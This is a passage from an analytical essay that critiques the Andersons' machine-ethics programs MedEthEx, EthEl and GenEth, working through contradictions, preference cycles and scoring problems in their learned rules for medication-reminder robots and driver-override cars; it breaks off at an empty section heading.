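Any differential above 6, not just 8, would work with suitable weights, because only the ratio between the two autonomy differentials matters, and it has to exceed 3. The original five-step scale allows such a ratio. If pressing a patient scored -2 when the refusal was fully autonomous and 0 when its autonomy was in doubt, the differentials would be 4 and 1, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 1 would fit all eighteen cases. MedEthEx instead scores any second attempt to persuade a patient at -1 and reserves -2 for compulsion. But it is natural to think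 that arguing with someone who has clear and settled reasons is a greater intrusion than arguing with someone who is frightened or misinformed.

The formal result is therefore correct, but it depends on a particular way of scoring the verdicts. The verdicts alone don't require a non-linear rule.

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, offer another way to keep the weights. In their model, each reason for or against an action has a weight, and further considerations can change it. An amplifier increases the weight of a reason, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it. On this model, the patient's refusal would be a reason to accept, and full autonomy would amplify that reason. Raising the differential to 8 has the same effect.

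### One comparison in five has two answers

The rule is consistent with its four negative training examples. Consistency in the ordinary sense is much more demanding, because if the rule makes one action preferable to another, it must never also make the second preferable to the first. Ordinary consistency was the first of the four tests that the Andersons and Armen set for an ethical theory.

Suppose a patient recovering at home has asked for phone calls instead of visits, but this wish is not fully autonomous. Visits would prevent severe harm (+2) but go against the patient's wishes (-1). Calls would prevent only some harm (+1) but respect the wishes (+1). Neither affects the patient's quality of life. The differentials for visiting are (1, 0, -2), which satisfy clause 3, and those for calling are (-1, 0, 2), which satisfy clause 2. Under the rule, each option is therefore preferable to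 the other.

Cases like this are common. The table sorts all 729 triples by their autonomy differential and counts those for which the rule makes the first action preferable, the second, or both:

| Autonomy differential | Triples | First preferable | Second preferable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 162 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81 | 58 | 46 | 23 |
| -1, 0 or 1 | 243 | 174 | 174 | 105 |
| -2 | 81 | 46 | 58 | 23 |
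| -4 or -3 | 162 | 0 | 162 | 0 |
| **Total** | **729** | **440** | **440** | **151** |

One of the 151 is the exact tie (0, 0, 0), where the rule makes an action preferable to another with identical scores. The other 150, about a fifth of all triples, are real contradictions. The rule always supports at least one of the two actions, so its output never shows that a case lies outside what it has learned.

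Adding the bounds of two clauses duty by duty, with -4 wherever a clause accepts any value, shows whether they conflict. If none of the three sums is above zero, some triple satisfies one clause while its reverse satisfies the other. Clauses 2 and 3 conflict because their sums are (0, -7, -3). Clause 2 also conflicts with clause 4 and with itself, and clause 3 conflicts with clause 4. Clause 1 conflicts with nothing. Anderson and colleagues gave automatic consistency checks as one reason for representing the rule in logic. This check involves only ten pairs, counting each clause paired with itself, and the published rule fails on four of them.

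In a contradictory case, the adviser can prove either action preferable to the other, so its advice could depend on which one the user entered first.

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, later proposed that if one clause supports the first action and another supports the second, neither is ethically preferable. This removes the contradiction, but a tie then doesn't mean that two actions are equally good. Suppose three actions differ only in non-maleficence, with values of 0, 1 and 2. Under the MedEthEx rule, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the third is preferable to the first.

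### When the worse action counts as preferable

Some actions can be compared without an ethicist's judgment. If one action is at least as good as another on every duty and better on at least one, it is the better action, provided the list of duties is complete. Decision theorists call this dominance.

The rule that the MedEthEx conference paper reaches after two patients fails this test badly. It makes an action preferable if its autonomy differential is at least 3, or if its non-maleficence differential is at least -3 and its autonomy differential is at least -2. Suppose one action is two steps better than another on both non-maleficence and autonomy, and equal on beneficence. Its differentials, (2, 0, 2), satisfy the second clause, but so do the worse action's, (-2, 0, -2), so the rule cannot identify the better action.

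The four-clause rule in the later article handles this pair correctly, because (-2, 0, -2) satisfies none of its clauses, but it still fails on similar pairs. If the gap shrinks to one step, the worse action has the differentials (-1, 0, -1), which satisfy clause 2, so the rule makes that action preferable. Clause 2 even covers (-1, -3, -1), where the action is worse on all three duties. Of the 124 triples in which the first action is worse on at least one duty and better on none, the rule makes that action preferable in 15. It also supports the better action in all 15, so Liao and colleagues' convention would turn these errors into ties, which are still wrong because one action is plainly better.

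All 15 come from clause 2, whose bounds are all below zero. An action can satisfy such a clause with small losses on every duty and no gain on any. Liao and colleagues print a rule for an eldercare robot with a similar fault. The rule has ten clauses and covers seven duties. An action satisfies one of these clauses if it is no more than one step worse at keeping the robot ready for work and no worse on the other six duties. If two actions differ only by one step of readiness, each satisfies this clause against the other.

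### Three actions in a circle

With two actions, the program needs only to compare them once. With three or more, the comparisons also have to fit together. Suppose a patient keeps skipping a prescribed drug, and a carer can report this to a doctor, remind the patient or do nothing. Let the three actions have these duty values:

| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
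| Report | 2 | 0 | -2 |
| Remind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | -2 | 0 | 2 |

Comparing reporting with reminding gives (2, 0, -2), as does comparing reminding with doing nothing. This satisfies clause 3, so reporting is preferable to reminding, and reminding to doing nothing. But comparing doing nothing with reporting gives (-4, 0, 4), which satisfies clause 1, so doing nothing is preferable to reporting and the preferences form a cycle. Treating contradictions as ties does not remove the cycle, because none of the three reversed comparisons satisfies any clause.

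The original MedEthEx procedure looks for an action that is preferable to all the others. Here it would find none and give no advice. A program that goes through a list of the actions and keeps the better one at each step would always return something, but reporting, reminding and doing nothing could each be the result, because it would return whichever of the three came last in the list.

It might seem that a few more training cases would break the circle. They would not, because the ethicist's four original verdicts already produce one. In the next table, each action is preferable to the one above it by exactly the differentials of the training case named, and the first is preferable to the last by those of case 3:

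| Action | Duty values | Preferable to the one above by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, -2 | |
| B | -2, -2, 1 | case 1 |
| C | 0, 0, -1 | case 3 |
| D | 0, -2, 1 | case 2 |
| E | 2, 0, -1 | case 3 |
| F | 2, -2, 1 | case 2 |
| G | 2, 2, -1 | case 4 |
| H | -2, -2, 2 | case 1 |
| I | 0, 0, 0 | case 3 |

All nine actions stay within the scale from -2 to +2. Any rule that considers only duty differentials and agrees with the four training verdicts must therefore produce this circle of preferences, whatever algorithm produced the rule. The proof that no weights fit uses the same arithmetic, because the nine differentials in the circle add up to zero. If weights did fit, each action would have a higher total than the one before, so the first action would have a higher total than itself, which is impossible.

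In 2006 Anderson and colleagues left open whether the relationships between duties are transitive, meaning that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. Anderson and Anderson later wrote, when they presented the GenEth program, that a rule of this kind can define a transitive relation over a set of actions. Some such rules can, but no rule that fits these four verdicts and these scores can do so over the whole scale. Changing the autonomy scores, as in the version with a differential of 8, would remove the circles, because a weighted sum gives every action a total and totals always form an order.

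### The learner's built-in assumptions

Unlike the circles, the contradictions arise because there are very few examples and the learner generalises as far as they allow. None of the four negative examples lies right next to the tie, so the training contains no close cases. The algorithm, in the article's words, "greedily occupies space" around a positive example until it reaches a negative one. Each clause grows into the empty region, and nothing in the algorithm stops another clause, or even the same one, from also covering the reversed triples.

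The permitted form of rule also matters. Every condition is a lower bound, so improving an action on any duty never makes it fail a clause it already satisfies. This is sensible for duties that always count in favour of an action. But a clause can have negative lower bounds on every duty at once, which is how clause 2 came to support worse actions.

One simple remedy is to add the exact tie to the negative examples. This requires no judgement from an ethicist, since no action is preferable to one with identical scores. The learner would have to raise clause 2's autonomy bound from -1 to 1, which would reduce the number of triples with two answers from 151 to 108. The revised rule would no longer support an action in any of the 15 triples where that action is plainly worse. However, it would give no verdict when two actions differ only by one or two steps of beneficence, even though the better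 one is obvious.

A stronger remedy is to reject any clause that fails the addition test, either with itself or with another clause. At least one rule with clauses of the same form passes this test and still gives the right answer in all eighteen cases:

1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. non-maleficence ≥ 0 and beneficence ≥ -2 and autonomy ≥ 1
3. non-maleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ -2
4. non-maleficence ≥ 0 and beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ -2
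5. non-maleficence ≥ 0 and beneficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ 0

This rule supports exactly one action in every comparison except the exact tie, and it always supports an action that is better on some duty and worse on none. The contradictions could therefore have been avoided while keeping logical clauses, although the circles necessarily remain.

Even so, the five-clause rule could be ethically wrong. It favours an action with the differentials (1, -4, 0), so one step less harm outweighs the largest possible loss of benefit. None of the eighteen cases tests this, and a slightly different set of clauses could reverse it without introducing a contradiction. Logical constraints can rule out absurd rules, but they leave many trade-offs between harm and benefit open. Unless an ethicist chooses among these, the learner's remaining inductive biases will determine which one it adopts.

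Alcaraz and colleagues measured how much a learner's fixed structure can contribute in their own model. They generated artificial cases from random networks of 50 considerations and estimated the weights from 200 cases using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. With the estimated weights, the model gave the right answer in about 90 to 96 per cent of new cases. When the researchers skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight, the model was still right in 62 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how it combined the weights. Most of its success therefore came from the structure the researchers had supplied. The test cases came from the same kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show whether real moral judgements have this structure.

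Restricting the learner to weighted sums would also have been a strong assumption, but a useful one. The learner would have failed on the four training cases, which would have alerted the ethicist to a problem with the scores. The more flexible clauses hid this problem by fitting the cases perfectly.

### Provisional rules and counterexamples

Anderson and colleagues answer such criticisms by saying that the trainer will tighten a clause when a counterexample appears. Anderson and Anderson likewise call verdicts on untested cases provisional. GenEth has a help function that suggests what type of case might refine the rule further.

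This is a good answer to the complaint that a rule learned from four cases will sometimes be wrong. Revision can also work quickly. If an ethicist judges that the patient at home should get visits after all, the trainer adds this verdict and its reverse, and has to raise the non-maleficence bound in clause 2 from -1 to 0. That single judgement reduces the number of triples with two answers from 151 to 103.

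But revision depends on someone noticing the error. A health worker who uses the adviser sees one recommendation and can't tell whether it comes from a training case or from a region where the rule contradicts itself. A program can find every contradiction before anyone uses the rule, so there is no need to wait for evidence. It could then give these cases to the ethicist to judge next, which would make good use of a scarce expert.

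More verdicts can't remove the circular rankings of actions that the first four verdicts created. Someone would have to withdraw a verdict, change the scores or restrict the rule to dilemmas with two actions. The restriction suits MedEthEx as an adviser on treatment refusals. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes such systems as producing rules for recurring dilemmas, and the rule works for this one. A robot with several possible actions needs one of the other two remedies. GenEth prompts the ethicist to add a duty or widen a scale when two cases with identical scores receive opposite verdicts, but no two of the four training cases conflict in this way, so that check wouldn't detect the circular rankings.

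## The medication-reminder robot

MedEthEx leaves every decision to a health worker, but the Andersons' next program, EthEl (the Ethical Eldercare System, about 2008), acts on its own conclusions. It reminds a patient to take medication and notifies an overseer, usually a doctor or nurse, when a refusal becomes serious enough. The Andersons gave EthEl the rule that MedEthEx had learned. They treated the two dilemmas as analogous, with notifying the overseer in EthEl corresponding to trying again to change the patient's mind in MedEthEx.

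Michael Anderson thought that even the simplest reminder machines faced ethical choices and handled them badly. A blog post, Moral Machines' *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium on AI in Eldercare* (2008), describes a video of one. The robot asks a woman to show her empty pill box and then lectures her on the importance of her medicine. Anderson found the lecture paternalistic, on the assumption that she was a competent adult. A relative also watches her over the internet, perhaps without her knowledge. The robot promises to tell her when her favourite programme starts, although it probably couldn't recognise when a more important duty should override a promise.

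EthEl decides whether to remind the patient or wait and, if the patient disregards a reminder, whether to notify the overseer. Reminding too often or notifying too soon fails to respect the patient's autonomy, but waiting too long lets the patient come to harm or lose the benefit of the drug.

### What the doctor enters

According to Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, an article the Andersons wrote in 2010, the overseer supplies five facts about each medication:

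- when the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could result from not taking it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest benefit to expect from it
- how long it would take to lose that benefit

Harm can be none, some or considerable. The program uses these entries to calculate how fast the duty values change. As time passes without the dose, it scores reminding higher on non-maleficence and beneficence and not reminding lower. Once the patient has disregarded a reminder, it adjusts the scores for notifying and not notifying in the same way. The robot stops waiting and acts when the rule makes acting preferable.

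*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, an essay that criticises the Andersons' reliance on Ross, gives sample values for reminding a patient about a missed dose. If the dose can safely wait more than an hour, a reminder after one hour scores (0, 0, -1). A later reminder scores (1, 1, -1), and one given when the danger is greatest scores (2, 2, -1). The first two values, for harm and benefit, change, while the third stays at -1 because each reminder intrudes equally on the patient's autonomy.

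### One refused dose, hour by hour

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A patient should take a drug at 8:00. The doctor has entered that going four hours without it causes considerable harm (2) and the loss of some benefit (1). Suppose harm and lost benefit grow linearly and the program rounds them down to whole numbers. Reminding and notifying each score -1 for autonomy, and leaving the patient alone scores +1. The values for notifying start from zero when the patient refuses.

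| Time | Differentials for reminding | Differentials for notifying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0, 0, -2 | | Wait |
| 9:00 | 0, 0, -2 | | Wait |
| 10:00 | 2, 0, -2 | | Remind, and the patient refuses |
| 11:00 | 2, 0, -2 | 0, 0, -2 | Remind again, but do not notify |
| 12:00 | 4, 2, -2 | 2, 0, -2 | Notify |

At 9:00 the harm has reached half a step, which rounds down to zero, so the second clause of the MedEthEx rule supports waiting. At 10:00 it reaches a full step. Reminding then scores +1 on non-maleficence and not reminding scores -1, a difference of 2, which satisfies the third clause. The lost benefit never affects the outcome, because the difference in benefit would have to reach 3.

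The overseer hears of the refusal at noon, when the harm reaches its maximum. This is too late, and the delay comes from the arithmetic rather than the ethical rule. If the values for notifying counted from the time of the dose, the robot would contact the overseer at 10:00, straight after the first refusal. If the program kept fractions, the reminder would come just after 9:00 and the notification just after 10:00. Either change would bring the alert forward by about two hours, but the ethicists' verdicts cover only the finished duty values, not how to calculate them.

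Another problem is that a tenth reminder counts against autonomy no more than the first, so the rule gives no reason to space reminders out. The essay's example is one every five minutes for two hours, which most people would find hard to bear. Lowering the autonomy value of reminding to -2 after several attempts would stop the reminders completely. The autonomy differential would be -3, and no clause of the rule would then support another reminder, even if the patient's life were in danger.

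### The missing question about autonomy

The example gave +1 to leaving the patient alone, which in MedEthEx means that the refusal is not fully autonomous. The essay's own sample gives +2 to not reminding, the value for a fully autonomous decision. This makes the autonomy differential for reminding -3 from the start, so under the MedEthEx rule EthEl would never remind anyone. The essay avoids this result by adding up each action's three values and choosing the higher total, which the MedEthEx rule does not do.

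A reminder robot needs to distinguish forgetting from refusing, and a confused refusal from a considered one. If a patient has refused a drug on long-held religious grounds, it might be right for the robot never to remind them again. That makes no sense for a patient who has forgotten a pill, because they haven't decided anything. MedEthEx relies on a health worker to judge which case applies, and none of the doctor's five entries replaces that judgement.

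Later versions of the rule drop the question. In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons write that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The earlier condition, that the decision is not fully autonomous, has disappeared. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print a rule learned specifically for the choice between notifying and not notifying. One action is preferable to the other if its differentials satisfy at least one of three clauses:

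1. non-maleficence ≥ 1
2. beneficence ≥ 3
3. non-maleficence ≥ -1 and beneficence ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -1

This is the MedEthEx rule without its first clause, autonomy ≥ 3, which required a health worker to accept every fully autonomous refusal. On the new scale, autonomy runs only from -1 to +1, so no refusal can score high enough to satisfy that clause. The third clause here is identical to the second clause of the MedEthEx rule. The other two match its third and fourth clauses, except that those also required an autonomy differential of at least -2. No differential on the new scale can fall below -2, so that requirement would have no effect.

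The robot would therefore report the religious patient from MedEthEx's first training case as readily as a patient in denial. That may be acceptable, because the overseer can still decide to respect the refusal. But by analogy with trying again to persuade the patient, the robot should not report this one, and nothing in the published rule suggests that anyone weighed the change. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim later used the same notification example to question rules based on ethicists' intuitions.

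### Nao and the imagined day

For the 2010 demonstration, the Andersons programmed their rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find a patient, walk over, bring the medication, talk with the patient and e-mail the overseer. According to AZoRobotics, a trade news site, the robot is meant to back off if the patient refuses a painkiller, but it may insist or report the refusal if the patient cannot do without the drug.

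The Andersons believed that Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They acknowledged that it could choose among only a few options, such as whether and when to repeat a reminder and whether to accept a refusal.

Readers of Anderson and Anderson's articles are most likely to remember a more capable, imaginary EthEl. This robot spends a day in an assisted-living facility, charging its batteries, offering to fetch drinks and alerting a nurse when a resident is in distress. In one added episode, a resident in the middle of a conversation puts off taking a pill that would make him more comfortable. The robot accepts the delay because little is at stake. It returns when the doctor's instructions indicate that he will soon be in a lot of pain, and when he ignores it again, it tells a nurse. The story describes well what a considerate reminder system would do. It also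 shows why two pairs of options are not enough, since the robot has to compare reminding one resident with helping another or with recharging.

### Six actions and seven duties

The Andersons worked towards such a robot with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a Nao robot with six actions: charging, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying the overseer and seeking a task. The robot assesses each action by seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm, do good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility.

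The list of ethical actions includes charging the battery. The Andersons argue that even some of a system's most basic choices have an ethical dimension. Staying fully awake instead of sleeping, for example, uses more energy and shortens the system's lifespan. Charging also matters to the patients, because the robot can't alert anyone if its battery is flat and is no use to them if it is always charging.

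The robot combines the overseer's instructions with data on its battery, movement in the room, the patient's spoken replies and camera images. These feed ten perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication", "persistent immobility" and "ignored warning". The perceptions in turn determine a table with one row for each action and one column for each duty. In the example that Anderson and colleagues fill in, harm, non-interaction and immobility score 0 for every action. The other four duties have these values:

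| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Seek task | -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares the actions in pairs, ranks them by the rule and carries out the top one, which here is reminding. If several actions tie for first place, it can choose any of them. The team connected this procedure to robot-control software that let it run about ten times a second, so a new perception could change the robot's behaviour almost at once. The control software handles steps with no ethical significance of their own, such as walking across the room.

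Reminding is better than engaging because it scores higher on commitments and the same on everything else. It also scores two steps higher on commitments than charging or seeking a task, but it scores two steps lower than charging on readiness and two steps lower than seeking a task on doing good. So the robot reminds the patient only because the rule puts the commitment to give a reminder above readiness and doing good in these comparisons.

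The table also departs from EthEl's way of scoring. It puts the value of the medicine under commitments and counts reminding as a mild failure to do good, presumably because the robot could be helping someone else. Notifying scores -2 for autonomy, one step worse than warning. MedEthEx reserved that score for forcing a patient. The -2 seems more accurate than equating notification with a second attempt at persuasion, because notifying an overseer brings in another person, while a doctor who tries again keeps the matter between doctor and patient.

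Six actions make 15 pairs to compare. Sorting the actions gives a reliable result only if the preferences contain no cycles like the three-action one in the MedEthEx rule.

### Explaining a choice by its precedents

The method provides a way to explain the robot's choices. After the robot acts, a program can identify the clause that made the action preferable and trace it to the training cases from which the learner derived it. Anderson and Anderson propose citing these cases and their origins to justify the action by analogy.

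In the case of the refused dose, for example, the 10:00 reminder rests on the third clause of the MedEthEx rule, which the learner built around the chemotherapy patient. The robot would justify the reminder by citing ethicists' judgment that a doctor should try again with patients who refuse chemotherapy because they falsely believe the cancer has gone. In both cases the treatment would prevent harm and the refusal is scored as less than fully autonomous.

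The analogy is weak. The cancer patient also stood to lose some benefit and was mistaken about a basic medical fact, while the robot has no information about why its patient refused. Still, the explanation is useful because a nurse can see the comparison and reject it. It is less useful when the inputs are wrong, because the robot would cite the same precedent even if the doctor had overestimated the harm or the robot had misheard the patient.

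### What the team demonstrated

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report that they implemented the approach in both a simulated and a real robot for eldercare. Alan Winfield and colleagues introduced the journal issue containing the article with *Machine Ethics*, in which they wrote that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this one. All five had very limited ethics, ran in constrained laboratory settings and were far from practical use.

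The Andersons report no trial with patients. They tested their rules by giving five ethicists written dilemmas, some about medication reminders. Such a test can show whether ethicists agree with a verdict when someone has already described the situation correctly, but not whether the robot would recognise the situation itself. Winfield and colleagues point out that perceiving risk and context accurately is hard even in controlled environments. A patient who has not moved for an hour, for example, might be asleep, absorbed in a book or seriously ill. A written test also can't show how patients would react to the reminders, or whether more of them would take their medicine.

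Small studies with older people are feasible. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* (Respess, Blalock and Lobaton) reports a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners interacted with a humanoid Pepper robot. The robot offered conversation and emotional support, but did not have to decide whether to report a refusal. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence of ethical reasoning in the elder-care robots then on sale.

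### Acting without a human filter

A health worker can ignore bad advice from MedEthEx, but the robot acts on its rule's verdicts even when they are wrong. The Andersons' main safeguard is to confine such machines to situations in which ethicists agree. They expect many such situations, since they think people will agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

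They may be right about medication reminders, where few people would object to a polite reminder or to a call for help in an emergency. But even if ethicists agreed about every case in the training set, that would not protect patients from the errors in the worked example, where the robot notified the overseer too late because of rounding and the choice of starting time.

The actions also differ in how easily someone can correct a mistake. Notifying brings a human back into the decision, and a nurse can disregard a needless e-mail. When the robot waits, nobody learns that it decided against sending a message. Since a missed alert can do far more damage than a false one, a cautious designer would set a low threshold for notifying, even though this would give the patient somewhat less privacy. Staff could also check the decisions not to notify by reading a log at the end of each shift, which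 would place almost no burden on the patient.

Some ethical robots use a "governor", which only blocks unacceptable actions. The Andersons want the rule to pick the best action at every moment, so that ethical considerations can also lead the robot to help someone. This is more ambitious and requires more information. A governor can sometimes block an action with little information about the alternatives, but a robot that has to find the best action needs every fact that bears on the choice. The ten perceptions include a patient's refusal of medication but not the reason for it, so the overseer still has to ask.

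## GenEth, a program that finds the relevant duties with ethicists

MedEthEx and EthEl began with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each. In GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, an ethicist and the program build up the duties, their scales and the decision rule as they work through cases. The ethicist describes a type of dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases one at a time. Anderson and Anderson published an extended version in the robotics journal *Paladyn* in 2018.

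GenEth keeps Ross's idea of prima facie duties but doesn't require the four principles. In a medical dilemma the ethicist will probably arrive at harm, benefit and autonomy again. The Andersons' main example is about driving, and one of its duties is to stay in lane.

### Features, duties and cases

GenEth defines its terms as follows:

- A feature is something about an action that matters ethically, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
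- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. Its duty value equals the feature's number, with the sign reversed if the duty is to minimise.
- An action is a list of duty values. Nothing else about it counts.
- A case compares two actions, one of which the ethicist has judged preferable. The program stores its duty differentials and creates a negative example from it, as MedEthEx does.
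- The decision rule has the same form as in MedEthEx.

The ethicist names features, and the program infers duties from the verdict about which action is preferable. If a feature is present in the preferable action or absent from the worse one, the program proposes a duty to maximise it. If the worse action causes harm, the program proposes a duty to minimise harm. The ethicist has to confirm each proposal, because the right action in a given case may well be the one that brings less benefit. Once a duty is confirmed, its feature counts in the same direction in every case, an assumption that particularists such as Dancy reject.

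Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability as "meta-features" rather than features. Meta-features affect the value of a feature at a given moment, and Anderson and Anderson leave them to the system that uses the rule. A car would therefore have to convert a small chance of killing someone and a near certainty of a dented bumper into duty values before it could apply the rule. This conversion is a large part of the ethical problem in driving, and the ethicist's verdicts don't cover it.

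### Contradictions between cases

If two cases have the same duty values, the same action must be right in both. When an ethicist enters opposite verdicts for two such cases, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist can then withdraw one of the verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ either in a feature that nobody has named yet or in degree, on a scale too coarse to show it.

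The Andersons tried this on the question of whether a reminder system should notify an overseer when a patient doesn't take a medication. It took four cases:

| Case | Right action | Problem | What the ethicist added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose will harm the patient | Notify | | Harm |
| Missing the dose will cost the patient a little comfort | Do not notify | No duty favours the right action | Benefit, then respect for autonomy |
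| Missing the dose will leave the patient with debilitating symptoms | Notify | Same values as the case above, opposite verdict | A wider scale for benefit, from -2 to +2 |
| Only a little comfort is at stake, but the patient doesn't respond at all | Notify | Same values as the comfort case, opposite verdict | Interaction |

After three cases, GenEth had produced the three-clause notification rule that later appeared in the Andersons' work on healthcare robots. The case of the patient who doesn't respond led to a duty to maximise interaction, which is probably the origin of the duty to minimise non-interaction in their robot with seven duties.

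This improves on MedEthEx. A silent patient is in a very different situation from one who says no, but MedEthEx's fixed list of three duties gives an ethicist no way to record the difference. The procedure also comes closer to reflective equilibrium, because a conflict between two verdicts can lead the ethicist to give one up. When ethicists disagree, Anderson and Anderson expect the program to show whether the ethicists see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

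The method depends on someone thinking of the silent patient, because GenEth can prompt for a type of case it hasn't yet covered but can't supply the details. It also has no test of whether a new feature matters morally. If an ethicist deferred to polite patients and reported rude ones, naming politeness as a feature would remove the contradiction just as naming interaction did, and the program would learn a duty to maximise politeness.

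### Learning from the driving cases

In the driving dilemma, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and an automated system can take control of the car. Anderson and Anderson use five duties: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane, to respect the driver's autonomy, to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The numbers in the table follow that order.

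| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Right action | Differentials for the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | 1, -1, -1, 0, 0 | 1, -1, 1, 0, 0 | Leave | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | 1, 1, -1, 0, 0 | 1, -1, 1, 0, 0 | Take | 0, 2, -2, 0, 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | 0, 0, -1, 1, -1 | 0, 0, 1, -1, 1 | Leave | 0, 0, 2, -2, 2 |
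| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind would hit the car | -1, 0, -1, 0, 2 | -2, 0, 1, 0, -2 | Take | 1, 0, -2, 0, 4 |
| 5. The driver is speeding heavily without any excuse | 0, 0, -1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, -2, 0 | Take | 0, 0, -2, 4, 0 |
| 6. A person is in the way, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't braked | 0, 0, -1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, -1 | Take | 0, 0, -2, 0, 2 |

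For the driver who avoids an object, the ethicist names only collision, lane and autonomy. Their values run from -1 to 1, so the differentials run from -2 to 2, and the most general rule sets all three bounds at -2. Only autonomy distinguishes this case from its reverse, (0, 0, -2). The program raises that bound by one step and obtains its first rule:

- autonomy ≥ -1

This leaves every driver in control, so it fails for the weaving driver. There the right action has an autonomy differential of -2, which the rule misses, while the reverse, (0, -2, 2), satisfies it. The program adds a lane condition to the existing clause and creates a second clause for the new case. The bound in that clause has to be 1, because the reverse of case 1 has a lane differential of 0:

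- lane ≥ -1 and autonomy ≥ -1, or
- lane ≥ 1

The drive to the hospital introduces the speed limit and imminent harm. The program leaves the rule unchanged because it already gives the right answer, based on the driver staying in lane and wanting to keep control. The emergency plays no part in that answer, so at this stage the rule would leave any speeding driver in control.

The bale of hay requires wider scales. The ethicist extends collision and harm to run from -2 to 2, and their differentials now run from -4 to 4. Leaving this driver in control, (-1, 0, 2, 0, -4), satisfies the autonomy clause, so the program adds a bound on harm to exclude it. It also needs a new clause that supports taking control. After four cases the rule is:

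- lane ≥ 1, or
- lane ≥ -1 and autonomy ≥ -1 and harm ≥ -3, or
- collision ≥ 1

The last clause could equally have been harm ≥ 1, which also covers the hay bale and none of the negative examples. The program's choice matters greatly for the pedestrian in case 6. The ethicist gives both actions a collision value of 0 in that case, apparently because "collision" means damage to vehicles. Under the four-case rule, taking control satisfies no clause, while leaving the driver in control satisfies the second, so the car would let the driver hit the pedestrian. Case 6 corrects this very bad mistake, which the rule allowed even though it fit four sensible verdicts.

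The scoring of case 6 is also odd. Hitting a pedestrian scores -1 for harm, while a vehicle running into the back of the car scores -2. GenEth doesn't prompt the ethicist to review these scores, because the two cases differ in other ways and have the same verdict, so no contradiction arises.

### The five-part rule and the child in the road

From all six cases GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if it satisfies at least one of these clauses:

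1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed limit ≥ 1 and harm ≥ -1
5. lane ≥ -1 and autonomy ≥ -1 and speed limit ≥ -1 and harm ≥ -1

Anderson and Anderson's summary of the rule sounds reasonable. Staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

Suppose that a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid them. If the car took control, it would steer back into the lane. Suppose also that taking control scores (0, 1, -1, 0, -2) and leaving the driver in control scores (0, -1, 1, 0, 2). The differentials for taking control are (0, 2, -2, 0, -4), which satisfy the lane clause. The differentials for leaving the driver in control are (0, -2, 2, 0, 4), which satisfy the harm clause. The rule therefore makes each action preferable to the other. Under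 the convention that the Andersons later adopted with Liao, such a conflict counts as a tie, and the car could do either.

In training case 1, a driver leaves the lane to avoid an obstacle, but both actions score -1 for staying in lane, so the system apparently wouldn't have steered back. The program therefore never had to compare staying in lane with avoiding an obstacle. It did learn an exception for speeding, because obeying the speed limit on the drive to the hospital conflicts with a passenger's safety.

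Another problem is that the list of duties includes staying in lane, which matters mainly because it prevents collisions and harm, and both of those are already on the list. The rule still gives staying in lane its own clause, with no conditions. An ethicist who used only harm and autonomy would have no difficulty with the child, since both duties favour swerving. GenEth is useful outside medicine because ethicists can name any feature, but this also allows them to list a traffic rule alongside the duty not to kill people.

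The driving rule produces many conflicts besides the one involving the child. Each of its clauses conflicts with every other, and the fifth, whose bounds are all negative, also conflicts with itself. The final scales allow 18,225 combinations of differentials, and the rule supports both actions in 12,995 of them, or 71 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the MedEthEx rule. Many of these combinations will never occur on a road, but the proportion is too high to dismiss. It also weakens one of the Andersons' arguments for inductive logic programming. They prefer it to decision trees partly because a rule extracted from a tree covers fewer cases outside the training set, but wider coverage is of little use where the rule supports both actions.

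### How far more cases help

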